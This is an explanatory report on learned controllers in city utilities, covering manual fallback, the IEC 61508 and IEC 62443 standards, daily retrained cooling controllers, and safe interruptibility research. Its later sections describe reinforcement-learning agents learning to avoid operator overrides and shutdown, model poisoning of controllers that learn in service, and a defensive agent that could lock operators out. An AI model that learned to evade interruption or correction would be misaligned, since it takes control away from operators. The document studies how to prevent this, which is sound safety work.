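The July attacks provide the best recent evidence that operators can run water systems by hand, at least for a few days. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain all kept operating, and American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* describes utilities shutting down control computers and sending staff to operate the equipment. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely, according to ASIS International. CSIS credits manual overrides and stored water with preventing flooding and contamination, although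 the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding.

This evidence probably overrepresents successes, because most of the affected Minnesota systems remain unnamed and a utility that struggled has less reason to describe its experience. At least some of these utilities also knew of the risk beforehand. Attackers had forced a small Pennsylvania water provider to switch a remote pump to manual operation in 2023 (Fortune, 2024), and CISA (2024) had warned the whole sector that it could happen elsewhere.

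Staff numbers limit how long manual operation can last. Braham's public works department has two people, and so does the water and wastewater operation in Cavendish, Vermont, according to McLaughlin. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota centre, pointed to an ageing workforce and competition for engineers. Braham's mayor, Nate George, said that another employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget.

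A rough calculation with invented times shows how many crews a city might need. Suppose it must visit 14 lift stations, as many as failed in Plymouth. Each visit takes 20 minutes including the drive, and a station can go two hours without attention. Two crews would take 140 minutes to visit them all, which is too slow. Three crews could do it in 100 minutes, but the city would need nine crews to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts. Most departments could manage one night by calling everyone in. A week would be much harder, especially if a storm filled the stations faster.

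The FBI and EPA urge utilities to practise manual operation and to test their backups and standby systems routinely. They don't say how many do, and the July reports don't show which of the affected utilities had practised beforehand. Useful drill records would include details that a written plan can't supply, such as how long staff took to reach each site, which switches failed and how long the crew could have continued.

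Some utilities have kept more manual work on purpose. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had left remote-control technology out of his system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time and money. His staff lose the convenience and possibly some efficiency, but they operate the plant in person every day. At a plant where a learned controller makes the routine decisions, staff get that practice only if the utility arranges it. The joint AI guidance from CISA and its partners warns about the loss of skill that can result.

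Whether operators can take over from a learned controller by hand depends on how often its settings must change. A person can set a coagulant dose at Drayton Valley and return to it later, but nobody could update the speed limits on Interstate 24 fast enough. The first fallback on Interstate 24 has to be automatic, and operators need practice in choosing and checking it.

McLaughlin reports that Vanderbilt University and a volunteer programme for rural utilities are working to train AI agents to defend water systems from attackers in real time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for the project. If such an agent can disconnect a PLC that it flags as hijacked, a false alarm could lock operators out of a healthy pump station. They would need a way to overrule the agent at the station that works without the network connection it had cut.

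## The standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62443

IEC 61508 covers the design, testing and upkeep of protective systems such as the probes that should have stopped the pumps at Taum Sauk. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems against intruders. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes both standards, which were written more for factories and process plants than for learned controllers. A city that installs a learned controller can still use IEC 61508 to work out what has to protect the public when the controller is wrong, and IEC 62443 to work out how to keep attackers out without also blocking the operators.

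### From a hazard to a safety function

Before the 1980s, engineers built trips from electromechanical relays, and many doubted that PLCs belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists their objections: software was harder to follow than relay wiring, its faults could stay hidden until rare conditions triggered them, and people could change it too easily. Engineers now object to neural networks on much the same grounds. The industry addressed the objections to PLCs with IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Manufacturers use it to certify products, while plant owners in the process industry mostly use a companion standard, IEC 61511.

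The work starts with the equipment under control, such as a tank with its pump and pipes, and the ordinary system that controls it. Engineers first leave out the safety systems to learn how dangerous the plant would be without them. A group of designers, operators and maintenance staff then uses prompts such as "too much", "too late" and "opposite" to look for ways the plant could depart from its intended behaviour. For each hazardous event, they estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do, and compare the result with the risk the owner or regulator accepts. If the risk is too high, they add safety functions or other protection, such as a wall around the tank.

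The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) suggests that this group invite a data scientist, who may recognise failures that the others don't know about. One is distribution shift, in which a learned controller operates in conditions unlike those in its training data.

### The four integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, such as stopping the inflow before a tank overflows, not to a whole plant. If the plant needs the function less than once a year on average, engineers measure its reliability by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. For functions that act more often or run continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

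| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The failure calculation covers parts that wear out or break, but not programming mistakes, which can defeat the safety function every time the same conditions arise. Higher SILs therefore also have stricter rules for design, programming and testing. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic, though railway signalling depends on it.

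### A trip that has to act more often

Suppose that a tank has a trip that stops the inflow when the water gets too high. For a trip that the plant seldom needs, Lundteigen gives this formula:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

A demand occurs each time the water reaches the trip level. If the trip fails once in 100 demands and the water gets that high once in ten years, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. The utility then installs a learned controller that saves electricity by running the tank closer to full, and the water reaches the trip level every two years.

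| Arrangement | Demands on the trip | PFD | Overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 1 in 10 years | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Learned controller, same trip | 1 in 2 years | 0.01 | 1 in 200 years |
| Learned controller, better trip | 1 in 2 years | 0.002 | 1 in 1,000 years |

The trip is unchanged, but the tank overflows five times as often. To get back to one overflow in 1,000 years, the utility needs a trip with a PFD of 0.002. That moves the trip from the edge of SIL 1 into SIL 2, which has stricter design rules.

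More frequent tests could achieve the PFD that SIL 2 requires, but they wouldn't meet its other requirements. For a simple trip whose hidden faults are found only by testing, the PFD is roughly half the yearly fault rate multiplied by the time between tests in years. If the utility used to test once a year, it would now have to test about every ten weeks. Extra tests shorten the time a broken trip goes unnoticed but, as Lundteigen points out, they don't make the equipment more reliable.

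The change is hard to spot from the trip's own record. If demands arrive at random, a plant that averages one every two years still has a 61% chance of having none in its first year. A one-year trial without a demand would therefore be poor evidence that the demand rate had stayed the same. High-level alarms, which go off before the trip does, would show a change sooner because they are more frequent.

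### Keeping the trip separate

The formula assumes that the trip is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. A shared sensor breaks that assumption. The NTNU (2024) slides divide a safety function into an input such as a sensor, the logic that decides, and a final element such as a valve. Suppose the tank's trip and its controller read the same level sensor, and one demand in ten happens because this sensor reads too low. In those cases, the controller overfills the tank and the trip does not act, because it receives the same low reading.

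At the old controller's rate of one demand in ten years, those demands alone cause 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year. The other demands add 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009. The tank now overflows about once in 92 years instead of once in 1,000, although the trip's logic and valve are just as reliable as before. A separate sensor would remove most of the difference, as long as the same fault can't affect both sensors.

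The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the ordinary control system to be independent of the safety functions that protect against its failures. Unless engineers develop the controller to safety standards, they also can't claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This limit would still apply to a learned controller that had run for three years without a fault.

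### Why learned controllers stay outside the safety function

A developer could try to build a neural network that decides when to trip the pump. Lundteigen names several properties that IEC 61508 expects of safety software and that such a network would struggle to provide:

- **A correct specification.** Training data take the place of a written specification, so there is little to check the network against.
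- **Freedom from design faults.** Reviewers can't read the weights line by line as they would read a program.
- **Simplicity.** The standard restricts what safety software may do so that people can verify all of it.
- **Predictable behaviour.** The function must respond as specified each time, including in conditions that the training data left out.

It's much easier to use the network for ordinary control and add a simple trip as a backup. The engineers then assume that the network will sometimes make errors and show that the trip can handle them. They don't need to explain the network's weights, but they must know how often it will raise the water to the trip level.

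This arrangement depends on a trip that can deal with the hazard. A float switch can stop a pump before a tank overflows, but no last-minute trip could prevent high water at Ringkøbing Fjord, where draining may have to start a day ahead. In such a case, some of the protection comes from the controller's own planning, so it's harder to justify treating the controller as ordinary.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers artificial intelligence only briefly. A table in Part 3, the part on software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among possible design techniques. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post by an engineer at the American chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at every higher level. Developers who use a technique that is not recommended are expected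 to write down their reasons and agree them with the assessor.

Lundteigen goes further, writing that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. But the table's entry covers only AI that corrects faults, and it recommends against that use without banning it. Part 7, which gives guidance, suggests that AI could usefully support supervisory actions. A developer would still have to supply the properties in Lundteigen's list, however, so in practice neural networks are nearly prohibited in high-integrity trips.

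A city can still use a learned controller for ordinary control, but the Institution of Engineering and Technology warns that AI outside the safety function can increase the number of demands on that function, as in the tank example. It expects many such systems to need a fixed, rule-based layer to keep them within safe limits, which is what a safety guard does.

### Impact analysis and renewed verification

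Under IEC 61508, anyone changing safety software must first do an impact analysis, which works out what the change could affect. Part 3 (IEC, 2010) then lists verifying the changed module again, verifying any other affected modules, and rerunning old tests to check that nothing else broke. For higher SILs or larger changes, the developers revalidate the complete system.

According to Lundteigen, changes such as a new setpoint or a transmitter with a different measuring range may require engineers to revise the original hazard analysis. Raising the tank's trip level by ten centimetres, for example, changes one number in the program but also leaves the valve less time to close.

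These duties apply to the safety function. A new version of a learned controller used for ordinary control doesn't automatically require the trip's software to be verified again, since that software hasn't changed. But if the new version fills the tank to a higher level, the old demand rate is wrong, and so is the SIL derived from it. An impact analysis limited to shared code would miss this.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

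In January 2024, IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report contains explanations and suggestions, not requirements, and presents its classification as an example. The first half of that classification is a set of usage levels, shown here with invented examples from a waterworks.

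| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; automated decisions possible | A neural network that trips a pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; no automated decisions | Software that flags a drifting sensor in the trip |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that writes trip logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can't decide automatically | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
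| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser that fills the tank higher |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An optimiser that can't change how often the trip acts |

The second half sorts the technology into classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a linear formula with a few coefficients that they can check by hand. Class II covers AI for which those standards are sufficient only with extra methods, such as additional testing. Class III covers AI for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the code that multiplies a neural network's numbers may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

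For a city's optimiser, the important line is between levels C and D, because TR 5469's table allows only learning during development at levels A to C and includes learning in service only at level D. The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the tank controller does. By that table, the tank's optimiser should be a frozen policy. If its network belongs to Class III, then according to the report, no known set of methods is adequate even for a frozen policy.

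The rule is less firm than the table suggests. Elsewhere, for levels A to C, the report recommends only very careful consideration before anyone uses a system that changes its own behaviour. RL Core's dosing agent at Drayton Valley adapts in service. Whether it would count as C or D depends on what its limits prevent and which safety functions the plant has, and neither is public in enough detail to tell.

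A controller needs "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" to reach level D. The report's example of segregation is a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer from interfering with each other. A hypervisor would stop a faulty optimiser from overwriting the trip's memory, but not from overfilling the tank. Preventing that requires behaviour control, such as a fixed maximum tank level in the PLC that the optimiser can't alter. If this maximum were far enough below the trip level, the optimiser's choices would not affect the demand rate.

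But a tight limit can remove the benefit of installing the optimiser. If the controller operates at the limit most of the time, the limit effectively determines how the plant behaves. The report therefore discusses both limits that vary with the state of the plant and monitors that switch to a simple back-up controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

Putting a person in charge doesn't always help either. The report gives the hypothetical example of an automated car that slows down on black ice. The driver sees a clear road, doesn't understand why the car has slowed, and takes over. An operator could make the same mistake by overriding a dosing agent whose dose looks too high, if the agent has detected a change in the river before the operator has.

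### The editions still in preparation

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance on AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI systems, and AI used to design safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 ended on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC originally planned to publish in 2026, which now looks unlikely for Part 3.

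The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but neither had appeared by early December. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The next edition of IEC 61508 won't contain a full set of rules for neural networks. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) describes a clarification in Part 1 on AI, human factors and security, which limits the related requirements to the hazard analysis and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. In Part 3, IEC adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and moves guidance on "data driven systems" into its own annex. In the 2010 edition, that term refers to ordinary software that engineers configure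 with tables of data, such as the track layout in a railway signalling system, rather than to machine learning.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

A failure rate of one in 100 demands covers only chance failures of the trip. An intruder who can disable the trip will do so when the tank is filling, and the PFD is then 1. Attackers attempted something close to this with the Triton malware in Saudi Arabia. IEC 61508 leaves most protection against deliberate acts to IEC 62443, so the overflow calculation is valid only if the two standards are applied together.

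In IEC 62443, an industrial control system includes the people who run it and the policies they follow as well as its computers, according to ISASecure, a certification programme for the series. A utility with good equipment can therefore fail to meet the standard if, for example, nobody removes the accounts of staff who have left.

Engineers divide the system into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). According to ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standard, the owner first identifies the system and makes an initial estimate of the risk, then draws the zones and conduits. If the risk is more than the owner can tolerate, a detailed assessment follows. Finally, the owner approves the documented requirements.

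For the tank, a sensible division would put the optimiser's server in one zone, the PLC and operators' screens in another, and the trip in a third. The standard calls for safety-related equipment to have its own zone, or for the owner to treat the whole mixed zone as safety-related. The conduit from the server to the PLC could carry only the level setpoint, so that someone who broke into the server could request a bad level but not reprogram the PLC. The trip needs no connection to the server.

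Each zone has a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

- **SL 1:** accidental or casual misuse
- **SL 2:** a deliberate attack with simple means, general skills and few resources
- **SL 3:** a sophisticated attack by people who know control systems and have moderate resources
- **SL 4:** a sophisticated attack by similar people with extensive resources and strong motivation

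Security levels (SLs) are numbered like SILs, but they don't measure the probability of failure. A SIL 3 trip has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on demand. SL 3 has no probability attached, because nobody can say how often a skilled group will attack a particular waterworks. A trip can therefore meet SIL 3 and still have hardly any protection against attack.

### The security requirements closest to override

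IEC 62443-3-3 (IEC, 2013), the part for complete control systems, begins with a constraint on all the requirements that follow. Security measures must not harm the essential functions of a system that has to stay available, unless a risk assessment supports the exception. Essential functions include the safety functions, ordinary control, and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. The attackers who locked water operators out of their PLCs in July 2026 took away that ability, and a badly designed security measure could also do so.

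Under the standard, the system must not lock the accounts that people need for essential functions, even temporarily. A login or permission check must not prevent a safety function from starting. If the firewall around a zone cuts off all outside traffic, the equipment inside must keep performing its essential functions. A city can test this by unplugging the connection. Golden Valley's water system would have had trouble with such a test, because its valves closed when communication stopped.

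Another requirement is that the system must be able to set its outputs to a state the owner chose in advance if an attack prevents normal operation. The matching rule for individual devices, in IEC 62443-4-2, applies to any loss of normal operation, whether or not an attack caused it. The owner can usually choose among switching the output off, holding the last good value and applying a fixed value. For the sewage pump in the earlier example, switching off would flood the station, and holding the last value would leave the pump at 55% during a storm. A fixed high speed would cope with the storm but might run the well dry on an ordinary night. The owner may therefore need a fallback controller instead of any fixed output.

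A further requirement, supervisor override, lets a supervisor set aside the limits on a user's account for a set time or sequence of events. An operator who normally can't change a dosing limit could then do so during an emergency without logging out and finding someone with a more powerful account. Supervisor override only changes permissions, so taking the learned controller out of the loop still requires a selector or a hand switch, as at any pumping station. The standard requires supervisor override only at SL 3 and SL 4, so a small utility that aims for SL 2 may buy a system without it.

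Dual approval, which applies at SL 4, requires two people to confirm an action that could seriously affect the process. The standard's example is a change to a critical setpoint. Dual approval would also suit raising the maximum level that the tank's optimiser may request, since that change is never urgent.

### When a login delays an operator

In the earlier pumping-station example, the wet well would overflow in just under 17 minutes if nobody stepped in. Suppose the operator mistypes a password under pressure and the system locks the account for 15 minutes, a common setting in offices. When the operator can log in again, less than two minutes remain before the overflow. The lock is there to stop intruders from guessing passwords.

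IEC 62443 gives priority to the operator's access in this case because the account serves an essential function. Under the standard's guidance, a utility can leave screens needed in emergencies unlocked if it protects them with a guarded room, vetted staff and a log of actions instead of an automatic lock. This works well in a control room that is always staffed, but badly for a tablet in a van.

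Several people can also share one login at a control station if they work as a group, so that nobody has to log in again at a shift change. The utility is then less certain who did what. It can use the duty roster to help identify who acted, but not when several people were in the room.

IEC 62443 does not require dual approval when an immediate response is needed to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown. By the same reasoning, one operator could take a learned controller out of the loop, but widening its limits would require two people. An intruder who abused the single-operator permission could only switch the plant to its fallback controller, though that could still cause harm if the fallback is poor.

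Supervisor override requires an available supervisor, which no software setting can guarantee. In a town such as Braham, with two people in its public works department, the supervisor may be asleep or may be the person who is locked out. A hand switch inside a locked building needs no login, because the door lock restricts access instead of a password, but someone has to drive there to use it.

Security updates create another conflict. Security staff want to patch a PLC at once because it may be open to a known attack. If the PLC performs a safety function, IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis and new tests first, because the patch could stop the trip from working. IEC 62443 allows compensating countermeasures, which substitute for a protection the system can't provide. For example, a utility might block the vulnerable connection at the firewall while engineers test the patch on a spare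 PLC.

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report known as IEC TR 63069, treats the safety and security risk assessments as parts of a larger one, so that a group can compare a measure's effects on safety and security before anyone installs it. The report also covers passwords and incident handling. The third edition of IEC 61508 refers readers to it. InstMC, a British professional body for measurement and control, recommends a mixture of technical, procedural and managerial protection for safety systems. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment published by the Greek standards body, would change the clause on essential functions in IEC 62443's rules for devices.

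### What remains open for a controller that changes itself

The rules for modification are written for a process in which someone proposes a change, others examine it, and the plant then runs the approved version. A controller that updated its own control rule every five minutes would leave no time for a separate impact analysis of each change, and an advance analysis of all the changes would have to cover control rules that don't exist yet.

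TR 5469 suggests that engineers identify in advance what could trigger a change in a learned rule, such as an anomaly or a planned update, and write a protocol for responding to it. It also notes that a plant needs a way to determine when a model can be updated safely and to detect a failed update. But it gives no measure of how much the rule may change before earlier tests no longer apply. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives "dynamic reconfiguration" in safety software the same rating as AI fault correction. TR 5469 mentions a robot that adjusts its own weights as a possible example of dynamic reconfiguration, and reports that the standard's entry is under review.

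Online adaptation also creates a gap in security. IEC 62443 calls for systems to detect unauthorised changes to software and data. With a frozen policy, a utility can compare the installed file with a trusted copy and treat any difference as suspicious. This doesn't work for a policy with online adaptation, because the policy is supposed to change. Someone who fed it false sensor readings could alter its rule through the ordinary learning process, without logging in or editing the file directly. TR 5469 describes this kind of attack, called model poisoning, as a risk during training, and a controller that learns in service is exposed to it for as long as it keeps learning. The comparison would still work for the guards and the learning code, which shouldn't change.

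The two standards also do not settle how to monitor the demand rate when the controller causing the demands keeps changing. Plants that follow IEC 61508 record when their safety functions act and can compare the count with what the hazard analysis assumed, which is a reasonable check on a controller that stays the same for years. If the tank's optimiser drifted from causing one demand every ten years to one every two years, the utility might need several years of records to be confident of the change, and by then the optimiser could have updated its rule many thousands of times.

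## Controllers that keep learning after installation

If a controller retrains every day, the version that engineers tested may be replaced within 24 hours. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of such a system. Google DeepMind and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, used the controller to cool a university campus and a large mixed-use building. Building cooling is not a city service, but no supplier has described a city controller that adapts in service in as much detail.

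### A cooling plant with a new model every day

Each site had chillers, which cool water for the air conditioning, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes the learned controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. The building's existing controls then maintained those settings.

The controller chose its settings in three steps:

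1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had limits of their own. The networks had the same design but different random starting points, so their disagreement gave a rough measure of uncertainty. The controller added this to each prediction and discarded any combination that might break a limit.
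3. It usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain one to gather information.

For example, suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 1°F, adding it to the average gives 45.2°F, and the controller rejects the combination. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the total is 44.7°F, and the controller keeps the combination as an option.

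The controller could never request a setting that broke any of the 59 fixed limits. The 24 limits on measurements held only when the predictions were right. In the trial, the learned controller broke these measurement limits about as often as the ordinary controls did, partly because engineers had set some of them too tight. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

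The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controls ran on alternate days. The team left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 13% less energy in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus. Engineers had improved the rule-based controls beforehand, so they were a stronger baseline than the controls in an average building.

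This is a much better test than any published for the dosing agent at Drayton Valley, but it covered only the milder months, and the savings were smaller in hot weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The savings grew during the trial, possibly because of the daily retraining, but Luo and colleagues list software fixes and cooler autumn weather as other possible causes. They did not run a copy without retraining for comparison, so the trial shows that a controller retrained daily can save energy, but not how much of the saving came from the retraining.

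### Returning to the ordinary controls

The design grew out of DeepMind's earlier work on Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms for that system. Most resemble features of a pumping station: monitoring for broken limits, constant communication between the remote software and the site, smooth transfers of control, and fixed rules as a backup. The software also discards actions it rates as uncertain, and the site's own control system checks each remaining action against separate limits. If the AI breaks a limit, control moves automatically to a "neutral state", which the post doesn't define. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority.

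Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They compared the system with the data centres' past performance instead of alternating controllers, so the 30% isn't comparable with the later 9% and 13%. They also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

In the two later buildings, the rule-based controls were the default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it found no permitted settings. The second case occurred because some limits conflicted with each other. DeepMind and Trane could each stop the controller by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. Luo and colleagues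 don't say whether a person also had to re-enable it after an automatic return to the rules.

The two controllers alternated daily, so each building switched between them dozens of times. Few of the city cases offer such good evidence that the fallback works in practice.

### How an override can change the controller

An operator's override also leaves a mark on the data, and a controller that learns from those data may change its behaviour as a result. Many reinforcement-learning methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the software moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

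new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × target

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Two common methods use different targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the value of the best action in the next state
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × the value of the action actually taken in the next state

Suppose the reward r is 1 and the discount γ is 0.9. The best next action has an estimated value of 10, but an operator forces one with an estimated value of 4. The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the old estimate for the current action was 10 and the learning rate α is 0.1, Q-learning leaves it at 10 and Sarsa lowers it to 9.46.

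If operators intervene half the time, the Sarsa estimate of the action's value settles at about 7.3. The controller then switches to another action worth 8, which avoids the situation in which operators intervene. This avoidance is an unintended result of averaging the overrides into the controller's estimates as if they were part of the plant.

### What safe interruptibility means

Installing an off switch is easy (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Training a controller that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off is harder. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gave this problem its first formal treatment in reinforcement learning. It treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. The interruption has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a policy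 to follow during the interruption, and a probability θ that the agent complies.

The agent's ordinary policy is safely interruptible if overrides don't stop it from eventually becoming as good as the best policy for a plant without overrides. For every interruption rule and interruption policy, there must be some choice of θ, rising towards 1, for which this holds. Once an interruption ends, such an agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

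Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this definition under certain assumptions and that Sarsa does not. Their counterexample has two options and a discount factor of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Option A gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but it leads through a state where an interruption forces an action with no reward. If the agent complies at least half the time, option A is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore settles permanently on B and never enters the state where someone could interrupt it.

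Sarsa needs only a small change to pass. During an interruption, the software updates the estimate using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. In the earlier example, the update would usually use the value 10 instead of 4. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a similar fix exists for policy-search methods, which adjust the decision rule directly.

### Assumptions that a real plant breaks

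The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. They also assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the learning rate shrinks over time in a particular way. A water plant does not meet these assumptions, because its measurements are continuous, its pumps wear out, and no utility will let a controller try every dose in every kind of river water. Engineers who want a controller to follow a changing plant also avoid shrinking the learning rate towards zero, because the controller would then almost stop learning.

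The compliance probability is an even bigger obstacle. If operators always intervene in the same state, an agent that always complies never learns what its own action would have done there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions. One of their schedules sets the compliance probability to θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1 and the agent takes a step every five minutes, it would obey 90% of interruptions after about 76 days and 95% after roughly 4,600 years. A smaller c raises compliance, but never to 100%.

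No utility would accept an off switch designed to fail some of the time. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that these slow schedules cover the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step. If operators leave the controller alone often enough in similar conditions, it can explore without ever ignoring an interruption. It still won't learn about conditions in which they always step in, though the operators may want that.

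Orseau and Armstrong also assume that engineers have written the correct reward, so an interruption contains no useful information about the task. At a real plant, interruptions often do contain such information. When Liu's first dosing agent stopped adding coagulant, an operator who restarted the pump would have been correcting a mistake caused by a reward that left out organic matter. Safe interruptibility prevents the controller from learning to avoid interruption, but someone still has to find out why the operators intervened and correct the reward or the limits.

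Planned interruptions also need different treatment. If a pump's controller will be offline for maintenance from 2 to 3 a.m., the utility wants it to fill the tank first. A controller that acts as if no interruption is coming won't do that. Orseau and Armstrong mention scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

### Neighbouring controllers

Learning controllers that are each safely interruptible on their own can still affect each other. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car loses time whenever Adam brakes, so it learns to follow too closely, which leaves Adam able to brake but afraid to.

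A revised definition replaces the original and applies to each learning step. Given the current estimates, the state and the action taken, the next update must not depend on how likely interruptions are. The agents must also keep exploring. With a suitable update rule such as Q-learning, agents that see all agents' actions can meet these requirements. Agents that see only their own actions fail, because a neighbour's override looks like a change in the environment. They can meet the requirements if they receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted and discard the data from that step.

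Adjacent traffic signals could run into the same problem. If a police officer holds one junction on green, a learning controller at the next junction receives unusual traffic and may adjust to it. Discarding every step in which any junction is overridden would prevent this, but a large network would lose much of its training data. If 50 junctions are each under manual control 1% of the time, independently, only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the steps have no override anywhere. The Interstate 24 agents avoid the problem because they share a frozen policy.

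### Data from overrides

Luo and colleagues found that running the system under its ordinary rule-based controls could make their networks worse. They started with less than a year of records from those controls, which had kept many settings nearly constant. A network could accurately predict energy use in those records from the weather and the cooling demand alone, which made its predictions useless for choosing settings.

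Even after redesigning the inputs, the researchers couldn't get the networks to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. They then trained only on data from days when the learned controller ran the plant, although they had about ten times as much data from the rule-based controls. Running on the rule-based fallback for a long time therefore adds little useful training data for a system like this one, and the plant may change in the meantime.

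Some records also mix the results of the two controllers, as could have happened at Drayton Valley. The networks there learned from the average power use over the 15 minutes after each decision. If the learned controller chose settings at 10:00 and an operator switched to the ordinary controls at 10:05, the ordinary controls would be running for two-thirds of that period. The training target would then include the effect of the override, much as it does in Sarsa. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover when they calculated the savings, but they don't say whether they also excluded them from the training data.

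Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting data can also mislead the controller. In an invented example, a dosing agent tries a low dose 100 times. The dose saves $5 in 90 of the runs, but in the other ten the water turns cloudy and an operator takes over, which costs $100 each time. On average, the low dose loses $5.50 per run. If engineers delete every run that ended in a takeover, the low dose appears to save $5 every time.

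El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion works in their model, where the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the action but not on the result that follows. Operators, however, often intervene because of the result, so deletion may still bias what the controller learns. RL Core says its Drayton Valley agent doesn't learn directly from takeovers, but that doesn't rule out this bias. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers a related risk, biased feedback loops, which developers must limit in systems that keep learning and that the Act classes as high-risk.

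### Testing a model that changes every day

To catch networks that ignored the settings, Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen tests based on what engineers knew about cooling plants. Each test changes one setting and compares the network's predicted response with the expected one. For example, when little cooling is needed, going from two chillers to one should reduce energy use. The average error across the tests became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model.

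These tests run quickly enough to repeat after every update, so they are more practical for a changing controller than a month of trials. The paper doesn't report whether each day's retrained networks had to pass them. A network could also pass every test and still select a bad action in conditions the tests don't cover.

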